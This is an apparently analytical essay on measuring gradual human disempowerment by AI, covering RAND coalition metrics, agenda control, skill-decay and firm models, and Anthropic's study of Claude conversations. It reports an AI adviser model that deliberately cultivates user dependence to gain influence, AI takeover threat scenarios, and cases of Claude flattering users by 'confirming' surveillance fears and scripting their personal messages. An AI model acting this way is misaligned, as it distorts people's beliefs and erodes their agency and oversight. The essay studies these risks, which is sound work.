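According to Moon and Boudreaux, erosion ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The simplest case is a dictatorship, where that coalition has one member. Arrow considered rules that always produce a consistent ranking of three or more options, respect unanimous preferences, and compare any two options using only the members' rankings of those two. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters* recounts Kirman and Sondermann's result that the decisive coalitions under such a rule form an ultrafilter, so the members shared by any two decisive coalitions are also decisive. In a finite group, repeatedly taking these overlaps leaves a single member, who is the dictator.

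Majority voting avoids this result by giving up consistency. Majorities can prefer a park to a school, a school to a clinic, and a clinic to a park. With five voters A, B, C, D and E, the group of A, B and C is decisive, and so is the group of C, D and E, but C alone is not. The RAND metrics need rules that relax consistency in this way, because under Arrow's conditions there would be a dictator even before AI was introduced.

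Taken literally, the end state of a single minimal coalition has little to do with AI. A jury that must be unanimous has one minimal coalition, made up of all its members. Five AI systems that decide by majority vote have ten, though no person has any say. A measure of distance from the end state would therefore rate the jury as having lost collective control and the AI committee as having kept it. The measure makes sense only if the AI systems act as one, or if the analyst also checks who belongs to the coalition.

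The claim that the end state is irreversible also needs support from outside the mathematics. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons for it: AI systems in control would have to choose to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to take over, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated. These reasons are plausible, but they don't follow from a count of coalitions. If a parliament can rewrite a committee's rules, it can remove five AI members from their seats. Analysts should therefore apply the metrics to the body that can change the rules as well as to the committee.

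### Influence without a vote

Agenda control is the hardest route to detect. Suppose a town has ten proposals for a vacant site. An AI system picks two, and five human councilors choose between them by majority vote. Any three councilors can still decide the vote, so there are still ten minimal winning coalitions, all of them entirely human. None of the three metrics changes if the analyst looks only at the final vote.

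The result is different if the analyst counts all ten proposals. The councilors cannot choose a proposal that the AI system left out, even if all five want it. Guaranteeing any given proposal therefore requires the AI system and three councilors. There are ten such coalitions of four. The AI system belongs to every one, and people hold 75% of the places in them.

Even 75% overstates people's power if the AI system can predict how the councilors will vote. It can then pair the proposal it promotes with one that a majority likes less. This fails only if the promoted proposal would lose to each of the other nine, which can be true of at most one proposal. The AI system can therefore get any one of at least nine of the ten proposals adopted without casting a vote. A human clerk who drew up the shortlist would have the same power, so a fair test would compare the two.

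Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people never learn of the options that AI excludes, so someone must record those options. The town could store the full list of proposals, or ask a few residents to draw up their own list before seeing the AI system's. It could then check how often a proposal the AI system left out would have won.

People can see every option and still follow an AI system's advice. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomized trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analyzed data with an AI agent and recommended a policy. On four analytical decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent favored. The participants did not know this. They followed the agent 86% of the time, and changing the option it favored shifted their choices by 72 percentage points.

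This result allows a rough comparison between advice and votes. In a five-member committee where the other four vote by coin toss, one member's vote changes the outcome 37.5% of the time. The agent had no vote, but it shifted the specialists' decisions by about twice as much. A coalition count would have attributed each decision entirely to humans. The comparison is loose because Herdağdelen and colleagues chose decisions with no clearly correct answer, where experts have the least reason to resist advice.

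*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how such influence could grow over time. In its smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard, valuable task and an easy, worthless one. Left alone, the person always picks the hard task. The AI adviser can send a message that lowers its approval by 0.1 units now but increases its influence by 0.01, which benefits it in every later round. Each round counts 5% less than the one before. In a 15-round session, the later gains add up to about 0.097, so the message isn't worth sending. In a 16-round session, they reach about 0.102, and the adviser's best strategy is to start building dependence. The numbers are illustrative, but developers could vary the length of sessions and measure whether their systems' advice changes.

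### What it would take to apply the RAND model

To estimate the RAND metrics for a real institution, researchers would first list its types of decision and who must agree to each. Statutes, delegation rules and approval logs contain much of this information. A bank's records might show that a small loan needs only the software's approval, while a large one also needs approval from two officers. Researchers would then weight each type of decision by how much depends on it, because otherwise a thousand automated furniture loans would count for more than one human decision to close a branch.

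If the two officers approve everything, the formal rules can still be misleading about who decides. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. These measures are easier to collect than data on coalitions, but the model has no formula for converting an override rate into a change in coalition membership. Planting errors in the AI's advice, or randomizing it as Herdağdelen and colleagues did, would show more about who is deciding.

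Nobody appears to have applied the metrics to a real institution by December 2026. RAND was still developing its "agency audits" in June. That month, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) called for a formal framework to clearly define gradual disempowerment. RAND had published one for the erosion of collective human agency two months earlier.

### Skills that fade with delegation

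One of Boudreaux's reasons for irreversibility, the loss of skill, has a model of its own. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, follow two quantities that run from 0 to 1. *H* is people's capability at a task, and *D* is the share of the work they delegate to AI. The model rests on three axioms: learning requires some existing capability, learning requires practice, and disuse causes forgetting. Together these give an equation for how capability changes over time:

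*dH/dt* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The part before the minus sign is learning, at rate *α*. Learning slows as people approach full capability and stops if they delegate everything. The small number *ε* lets someone with no skill start learning again. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, which happens at rate *β* multiplied by a term that grows with delegation. With the paper's baseline values (*α* = 0.05, *β* = 0.03 and *ε* = 0.01), people whose capability is 0.8 improve if they delegate less than about a quarter of the work and lose skill if they delegate more.

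A second equation describes delegation:

*dD/dt* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

Here *K* is the AI's capability and *D̄* is the average level of delegation in the population. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and also when others delegate. The constants *γ* and *δ* set the strength of these two effects.

For any *K* below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep full capability and delegate nothing, or lose all capability and delegate everything. To see which would happen, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people who started with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their work. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at *K* = 0.85 and to 0.16 at *K* = 0.90. Park and colleagues place the threshold near 0.85, where capability falls most steeply. This threshold stayed between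 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the rates, the social pressure and the range of tasks AI covers.

Without randomness, full capability remains a stable outcome until *K* reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to chance fluctuations that push people toward dependence, but the starting point is enough to produce a collapse at *K* = 0.85. In the baseline, *γ* and *δ* are equal, so delegation falls only if *H* is greater than *K* + *D*. At *K* = 0.85 and *D* = 0.1, this requires a capability above 0.95, but people start at 0.8 and gain less than 0.005 per time step. Delegation passes 0.15 after about seven steps, and from then on it could fall only if capability exceeded 1, which is impossible. A profession that began with more skill or less delegation could therefore have a higher threshold.

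The claim of irreversibility is also weaker than it sounds. The paper warns that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. But if people lose all their skill and the AI then disappears, the capability equation returns them to 0.5 after about 92 time steps, compared with about 69 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.1 under full delegation. The paper's supplement gives a recovery time of about 2,000 steps, but this ignores how learning speeds up as skill returns, and a separate calculation in the main text gives 77.8. In this model, people stay trapped mostly because they keep delegating while a better AI is available.

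The model also has no term for people's desire to do things themselves. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but people still study and play chess. They may be less willing to keep practicing tax law once programs do it better.

Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate to four published cases of skill loss among students, doctors, satellite navigation users and airline pilots. The doctors' detection rate, for instance, fell by 21% in 12 weeks, which gives a forgetting rate of 0.02 per week. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these cases cannot test the model, because a rate fitted to a single decline always matches it.

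They also fitted the capability equation to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, between 2003 and 2022. Internet use stood in for delegation, though it is a poor proxy for delegating mathematics to AI. The fit accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores with three parameters, and they report that it beats simpler curves even after a penalty for extra parameters. But much of the variation is between countries whose scores already differed at the start. The equation appears to need a starting score for each country, and the count of three parameters leaves these out.

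Neither exercise tests the delegation equation or the threshold, as the paper acknowledges, and it calls the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model. To test the threshold, researchers could randomly assign workers AI systems of different ability, measure the workers' unaided skill every month, then take the AI away. The model predicts a sudden drop in skill above some level of AI ability, and little recovery among the workers who lost the most. A smooth decline followed by a quick recovery would be evidence against the model. No one seems to have applied the model to a particular institution. The closest application has been to national school systems.

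The simulations also suggest that the headline figure overstates how much practice helps. At *K* = 0.90, people required to do 20% of tasks without AI end up with 92% more capability than in the baseline simulation, but this is only 0.305 compared with 0.159, so they would still have lost most of the skill they started with.

### Firms that keep people until they don't

People mostly work in teams, and a team can outperform an AI system that is better than every person on it. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from the AI developer Google DeepMind, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) build a model of firms around this fact. They separate competence, or skill at tasks, from coordination, which determines how well productivity holds up as a firm grows.

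In one example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores in the two skills, which a low score in either skill pulls down sharply. Each specialist working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 in each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI system that scores 4 at both tasks is therefore more competent than either specialist alone but less competent than the two together.

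Coordination limits the size of firms. When the average coordination score *c* is below 1, the most productive firm in the example has 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1 workers. That is six workers at the specialists' score of 0.75 and about 43 at 0.96. Above 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, so in a large enough market one AI firm ends up supplying nearly everything.

Imas and colleagues then improve the AI in two ways. In one, the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its task skills rise from 3 to 3.4. A firm that employs both people and AI gradually reduces its specialists from 4.58 to zero (the model allows fractions of a worker), so someone counting jobs would see the decline coming.

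Along the other path, the AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, and then all twelve lose them. The arithmetic explains why. A human team produces about 13.8 units per worker. An AI-only firm produces about 12.2 units per copy when coordination is 0.80 and about 13.7 when it is 0.85. A worker and a copy both cost at least 1 in this example, so once the AI firm passes 13.8, no human-only firm can match its price. (The resemblance to the threshold of Park and colleagues is a coincidence, since theirs concerns ability at a task.)

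These are alternative paths, so the model does not predict a gradual decline followed by a sudden one, although a real economy could go through both. The sudden drop also depends on all twelve specialists being equally productive in their teams and having the same lowest acceptable wage. If some would accept less or worked in better teams, the losses would be spread out. Even so, the example shows that counting people can fail to warn of a sudden drop, because a measure of the human firms' composition would stay at 100% human until it happened.

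Wages could give an earlier warning than the number of jobs. In another version of the example, AI that only matches the average person's competence and coordination puts nobody out of work, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 because AI firms drive down the price of what they make. The premium over what people could earn elsewhere reflects how much firms need them, so it may be more informative than the number of jobs for the argument about implicit alignment. It would not give a warning along the gradual path, where wages are already at the minimum.

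The model does not specify who owns or directs the giant AI firm. If a few shareholders control it, the result is a concentration of power. If they own it but do not control it, the result is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The equations for output and wages are the same in both cases.

Imas and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and say their scenarios are not forecasts. They have not fitted the model to a real firm, and apparently nobody else has. They cite some early evidence on coordination, including benchmarks on which teams of AI agents failed 41–87% of tasks. In another study they cite, adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39–70%. These results suggest that AI systems still coordinate poorly, but they don't give a value for *c*.

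A software company could estimate *c* by assigning comparable projects to teams of 1, 4, 16 and 64 copies of an AI system and measuring the usable output per copy. If output per copy peaks and then falls, *c* is below 1, and the team size at the peak indicates how far below. The company could also run human and mixed teams on the same projects and compare their costs. Repeating both tests with each new AI system would show, while people still had their jobs, how close AI-only teams were to undercutting the human and mixed teams.

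## Measuring the effects of AI use on individual people's agency

Researchers have far more data on individual people than on committees or firms, because the companies that run AI assistants log what people ask, while few institutions record how AI changes their decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, 2026) analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, which supplied the data, and Douglas and Duvenaud had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

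### Distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions

The study concerns situational disempowerment, which is the extent to which a person's beliefs are inaccurate, or their value judgments or actions do not reflect their own values, in a given situation. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the land is only scrub. It might distort their value judgment by pressing them into ranking jobs above wildlife when they care more about wildlife. Or the person might be short of time and submit an AI-drafted comment that misstates their view, which distorts their action even though they understand the facts and know what they want.

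This definition doesn't depend on how much power a person has. A prisoner with hardly any options can be situationally empowered by understanding their situation and acting on their own values within it. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but owns a GPS device is no worse off by this standard.

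A transcript seldom shows what a person really values or what they did after closing the app, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measure disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to distortion. They compare this to the position of doctors, who control prescriptions and shape how patients understand their own health. Doctors therefore always have the potential to disempower patients, but good doctors don't do so. Sharma and colleagues count disempowerment as actual only when the transcript contains signs of it, such as the user regretting a message they sent or acting on a false belief.

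Measuring actual disempowerment properly would take a comparison with life without the assistant. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* defines an index of this kind:

*Dis* = *V*₀ − E[*V*ₜ]

The index is *V*₀ − E[*V*ₜ], where *V*₀ is the value of what the person could have attained without an AI adviser and E[*V*ₜ] is the expected value, as of time *t*, of the outcome with one. Chat logs contain neither quantity. Both are measured by the person's original goals, so an adviser can't improve the result by changing what the person wants. If someone could have reached 10 alone and is now heading for 7, the index is 3. If they are heading for 12 instead, the index is −2, which is negative because the adviser has helped.

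### How the classifier works and how often it errs

To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which language models read the conversations and researchers see only ratings and summaries of groups. The sample covered one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations barely relevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total.

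A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales covered the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions. The other four covered conditions that might make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it, and vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis.

To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the small screening model discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for distortion, so screening lowers the count somewhat.

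These checks are too small to support the rates of severe cases. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of the total, as severe for distorted beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to one conversation in 200, nearly half of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A test on 50 conversations can't detect an error rate that low.

The authority scale was meant to find users who submit to the AI, but it also mistakenly picked up users who made the AI call *them* "Master". This reversed pattern was the second most common type of "authority projection" in the sample. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

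### What the conversations contained

The approximate rates below come from the summary that Anthropic published alongside the paper.

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
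| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Even the most common severe distortion appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But at that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Distortion became more common as vulnerability rose, though vulnerability describes the user's circumstances, not an effect of the AI.

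Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer. Users appeared to adopt false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to act against their values in 0.018%, while the classifier found no actual distortion of value judgments. Sharma and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, because someone who regrets taking advice may never tell the assistant. Their argument is sensible, but they had only a handful of confirmed examples to check this classifier against, so it may also have overcounted.

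The rate of potential distortion varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with about 5% each for health and for society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations.

In the flagged conversations, Claude agreed too readily with users more often than it invented falsehoods, which it rarely did. Some users suspected that relatives or government agencies were watching them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as proof. Others asked whether their partner was abusive, and Claude gave a firm verdict after hearing only their side. In the most common pattern involving users' actions, Claude wrote complete messages for them to send to a love interest or family member, sometimes with instructions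 on how many hours to wait. Some of these users later wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition.

In nearly all of these cases, the user had asked for the verdict or the script, and few users pushed back. A friend might also have taken the user's side, and long before AI, people regretted letters that friends had helped them write. The study didn't compare Claude with human advisers, so it can't show whether Claude distorts people's judgment more or less than the people they would otherwise ask.

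### Why flagged conversations became more common

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward personal topics can't fully explain the increase.

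The rise began before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025, and it steepened soon afterward. But the steeper increase was spread over several months, whereas a change caused only by the new models should have appeared at once. Users may have become more willing to confide in an assistant, or more vulnerable people may have begun to rate their conversations.

Better models alone could produce the rise without distorting anyone's judgment more often. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are potentially disempowering and 500 are complaints about basic errors. If a better model prevents 400 of the complaints, leaving 600 rated conversations, the share that is potentially disempowering rises from 2% to 3.3%. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations. A panel that followed the same users for a year, whether or not they rated anything, would rule out several.

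Users also gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but it stayed high when they had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Training an assistant directly on these ratings could therefore reward distortion. However, the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

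Companies usually train on such ratings indirectly, through a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers in general. Training with this model would therefore do little to encourage or remove the behavior, although the AI grader that judged the answers sometimes rated near-identical ones differently.

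### Who leads the conversation

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring picture of the same assistant. They are independent researchers at Stanford University, though Anthropic supplied the data and ran Clio for them. In 72% of 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026, people led and the AI assisted. In another 18%, the AI did the work with little or no human input. That share was 59% for making presentation slides and 5% for personal medical guidance.

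Sharma and colleagues found health among the riskier topics. Both findings can be true, because a person can lead a conversation and still let the assistant make the decision. For example, they might describe their symptoms, ask ten follow-up questions and then do whatever the assistant recommends.

Shao and colleagues also found that users copied answers unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks and 13% of those with the highest stakes. Substantial reworking rose from 46% for trivial tasks to 60% for consequential ones, then fell to 52% at the highest stakes, where more people only asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues interpret this last change as a sign of close scrutiny in their results section, but in their conclusion they say it may show that oversight weakens where it matters most. We can't tell which interpretation is right without knowing what users did next.

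Another weakness is that Shao and colleagues report no accuracy figure for the classifier on new conversations. They tested each scale on ten conversations, where the classifier initially agreed with human labels 56% of the time, and revised the instructions until it agreed on all ten. The data also exclude products such as Claude Code, in which AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, so the 18% figure probably understates how much work people now hand over entirely.

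### Benchmarks and other companies' assistants

Differences between assistants' chat logs can come from the assistants or from the people who use them. A benchmark isolates the assistants' behavior by giving them all the same messages. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviors that they think support human agency: asking clarifying questions, respecting the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. Each behavior has 500 test messages, all written by AI. An AI judge starts each answer at ten points and deducts points for faults. In one test, a statistics student asks for help working out a puzzling result but doesn't want to be told the answer. One model asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment, and scored ten, while another explained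 the result and scored zero.

Average scores were low, from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting values. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting values. That test gives the user an eccentric priority, such as caring more about palindromes than money, and checks whether the assistant goes along with it. Scores could also change quickly between versions of a company's models. On keeping social boundaries, which includes declining to act as a user's romantic partner, versions of Claude 3.5 scored 89–94% and Claude 4 models scored 12–24%. The first Claude 4 models came out shortly before flagged conversations in the ratings data began rising faster. This timing makes it more plausible that the models contributed, but it doesn't show that they caused the faster increase, and they can't explain the rise before their release.

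Whether these behaviors support agency is a matter of opinion. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, a typical rater's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The AI judge's agreement was higher, at 0.58, so it is a fair stand-in for average opinion. But when people disagree this much, matching their average opinion does little to show that the judge's scores measure agency.

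The tests also consist of single messages, whereas the worst cases in the Claude data developed over dozens of exchanges. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, partly address this by simulating six-turn conversations. They combined 809 measures from 26 benchmarks and ran ten leading models through 48,540 conversations. The models showed desirable behavior in 69% of the tests for it but avoided harmful behavior in only 53% of the tests for that. Expert reviewers agreed with the AI judge in 83% of the cases they checked. Because the users are simulated, the scores measure only the assistants' behavior, not changes in people's beliefs or decisions.

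As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the study by Sharma and colleagues on another company's assistant, although they published their prompts for that purpose. The closest figures for ChatGPT come from its developer, OpenAI, which found signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Sharma and colleagues counted Claude conversations instead, so the two companies' rates are not comparable.

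*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) examined distorted beliefs in simulated conversations with ChatGPT. Another AI played the user, starting from 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience, and research assistants graded each of ChatGPT's replies for flattery, pushback and six other behaviors. An audit like this can compare versions of a product but can't show how often real people have such conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzes real conversations, but with its own codebook, which includes items such as a chatbot claiming abilities it lacks.

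A proper replication would be fairly cheap. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Anyone could run the published prompts on it. The models are old and the users are not typical, so the rates would be a poor guide to ChatGPT today, but human raters could read the conversations freely and measure the classifier's errors on a sample of thousands.

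### What people can do when the AI is gone

Sharma and colleagues leave most loss of skill out of their definition, but it affects whether people could take work back from AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four Polish centers introduced AI software that points out suspicious tissue. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done *without* the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

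*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss. It calls the result an early signal, because the study did not assign examinations at random, and the season or the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods. Even if the software caused the drop, the 19 doctors may have paid less attention on days when it was off rather than lost skill, and their attention might have returned after a few weeks without it. Researchers could test this by removing the software for several months and checking whether detection recovered.

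Patients may still have gained overall if the software found more adenomas when it was on. Randomized trials had found that it did, but studies of everyday practice have since put this in doubt, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a report on a prospective Norwegian trial.

Evidence from education is stronger because it includes a comparison between designs. Bastani and colleagues found that students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than a control group on later exams without it. Park and colleagues cite this result in support of their model of dependency. Students whose AI tutor gave hints but no direct answers showed no such decline, so a product's design can prevent the loss, at least over a few sessions.

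Students don't necessarily use AI that way on their own. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), an AI classifier judged that students used ChatGPT to support their own work in 49% of conversations and to replace it in 26%. In HumanAgencyBench, the typical assistant gave the answer even when the simulated student had asked it not to.

### From individual conversations to collective influence

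Sharma and colleagues connect their results to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues by considering teams of humans and AI. They expect people to compete with such teams before competing with AI systems that work alone. If the teams win because they are more productive, but their work expresses values that their human members do not hold, then more and more important work will drift away from human values. Sharma and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they test only a small part of it.

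The argument holds only if people's work with AI reflects their values less well than their work without it. To test this, researchers could ask people to write down their priorities for, say, a hiring policy, then randomly assign half of them to draft it with an AI assistant. A month later, each person would judge how well their policy matched their priorities. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment in which opinionated language models shifted the views people expressed in writing, so such an effect is possible.

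For competition to displace human values, teams that hand over their judgment to AI must also outperform teams that use AI but keep their own judgment. Otherwise competition would eliminate only people who refuse to use AI, and human values could survive in the remaining teams. A test therefore needs three groups: people alone, people who direct an AI closely, and people who mostly accept what it produces. *HAS-Bench* (2026) partly follows this design by varying how much a simulated human participates in a task and measuring success, safety and the burden of human intervention. Researchers would have to use real people and also measure whether those people got the result they wanted.

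Finally, the distortion has to occur in work that shapes institutions. So far the highest rates are in conversations about relationships, and the lowest are in software, which matters far more to the economy. The screening caused part of this gap by removing purely technical conversations, on the assumption that they could not disempower anyone. But someone who lets an assistant decide how a benefits system ranks applicants may be making a value judgment without noticing. To find such cases, researchers would need workplace logs and a classifier that looks for value judgments in technical choices.

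Even perfect data on individuals would leave the collective effect uncertain, because that depends on the direction of the errors as well as their number. Suppose 1,000 residents use an assistant to write to their council about the forest, and 520 want to protect it while 480 want to build. If the assistant reverses the position of 5% of the people on each side, it misrepresents 50 residents, but the council still sees a majority for protection (518 to 482). If it reverses only 5% of those who want protection, it misrepresents 26 residents, and the council sees a majority for building (506 to 494). A researcher who only counted distorted letters would rate the first case as nearly twice as bad, even though only the second changes which side appears to have the majority.

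People can also lose collective influence without any individual distortion. All 1,000 residents might understand the issue and write exactly what they think to the council, which ignores them because it no longer needs their taxes or votes. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues could happen with or without situational disempowerment.

The council could study both problems at once by asking a random sample of residents to state their position in one line before they opened an assistant. It would then compare these statements with the letters the residents sent. If the letters consistently differed from the statements in the same direction, that would show that the assistant was distorting residents' views. Comparing the statements with the council's decisions over several years would show whether residents' views still affected those decisions.

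## Indicators for economies, governments and culture

To study human influence over a whole economy, government or culture, researchers need figures that somebody already collects and that can stand in for that influence. A town council, by contrast, can ask its residents what they want and compare the answers with what it does. In May 2025 Douglas asked which features of the world to track, how to measure or approximate and forecast them, and how to build a representative portfolio of indicators. A good portfolio would somehow allow for things that matter but are hard to measure. Douglas also asked how to act on the results without encouraging people to game them. Economists call this Goodhart's law: people rewarded for improving a figure find ways to do so without improving what it was meant to measure.

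According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), the original paper by Kulveit and colleagues suggests that governments could track four things: AI's share of economic output, large companies' reliance on it for important decisions, its share of cultural production, and its use by policymakers and legal institutions. The paper sets no thresholds, so a minister who learned that AI produced 30% of national output would not know whether to act. More importantly, all four indicators measure AI's activity instead of people's remaining ability to change things, which is the subject of the theory.

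### Use and influence

In a survey of French firms with at least 20 employees, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% used generative AI in early 2026. This figure is a good measure of use but shows very little about influence, because a firm that uses AI to translate its manuals counts the same as one that uses it to decide whom to dismiss. Only 31% of the firms using generative AI had seen productivity gains, so many had probably not changed how they worked very much.

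Construct validity is the main problem. A valid indicator of human influence should fall when people lose influence, but not merely because they change their tools. The most direct test is whether outcomes still change when people's preferences change.

Imagine two towns that each decide 100 housing applications a year. In the first, AI drafts every decision, and in the second, officials write everything themselves. Over five years, the share of residents who want more housing rises from 40% to 60% in both towns. Approvals rise from 45 to 65 in the first town and stay at 50 in the second. If *P* is the percentage of residents who want more housing and *O* is the number of approvals, a simple measure of influence is

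*r* = change in *O* / change in *P*

*r* is 20/20, or 1, in the first town and 0 in the second. Someone who measured AI use instead would wrongly identify the first town as the one where people had lost influence.

Real cases are harder because something else may have changed both preferences and outcomes. A housing shortage could lead residents to support building and also force the council to allow it, which would make *r* high even if the council ignored its residents. Preferences can also follow outcomes. If software chose 65 approvals and then persuaded residents to want them, residents and council would agree perfectly, but the residents would have had no influence.

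Researchers therefore need preferences to change for a reason unrelated to the council or its software. They could hold public debates on housing in randomly chosen neighborhoods, then check whether decisions changed more there than elsewhere. The test would fail if the debates changed nobody's mind. It would also miss influence that people have but do not use, because satisfied residents have no reason to push for anything.

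David Duvenaud said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that researchers would have to define what it means for a group to want something and be unable to get it. He once suggested tracking rates of sexually transmitted disease. A steep fall might mean people had become too isolated to have relationships, but it might also mean public health had improved. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that using AI to make better decisions could be empowering at first and disempowering later. An indicator that can move in the same direction for good and bad reasons needs a second measure to show which reason applies.

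### The economy

Labor's share of income is the portion of an economy's output that people receive for their work, including benefits and an estimate for the self-employed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at about 54% for nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The figure is easy to obtain, but it is consistent with several competing accounts of who holds power. It had also been falling since about 2000, long before companies could buy generative AI, so a further fall would not by itself be evidence that AI was the cause.

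The share of tax revenue that comes from wages is closer to the theory, because it concerns how much a state depends on its people's work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes annual figures on tax revenue. In its average member, personal income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of tax revenue. This somewhat overstates the share from wages, because personal income tax also covers dividends and other investment income.

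A change in tax law can also move the share of government revenue that comes from wage taxes, even when nothing else has changed. Suppose a government raises $50 billion from taxes on wages, $20 billion from sales taxes and $30 billion from taxes on profits. If it cuts wage taxes by $10 billion and raises sales taxes by the same amount, the share from wages falls from 50% to 40%. But workers pay most of the sales tax out of their wages, so the government depends on their work almost as much as before. A better indicator would estimate how much revenue the government would lose if people stopped working, including lost sales taxes.

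Employment of young workers has received the most attention. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used US records from ADP, a payroll company. It followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It divided occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, estimated mainly from ratings of how easily language models could do each occupation's tasks.

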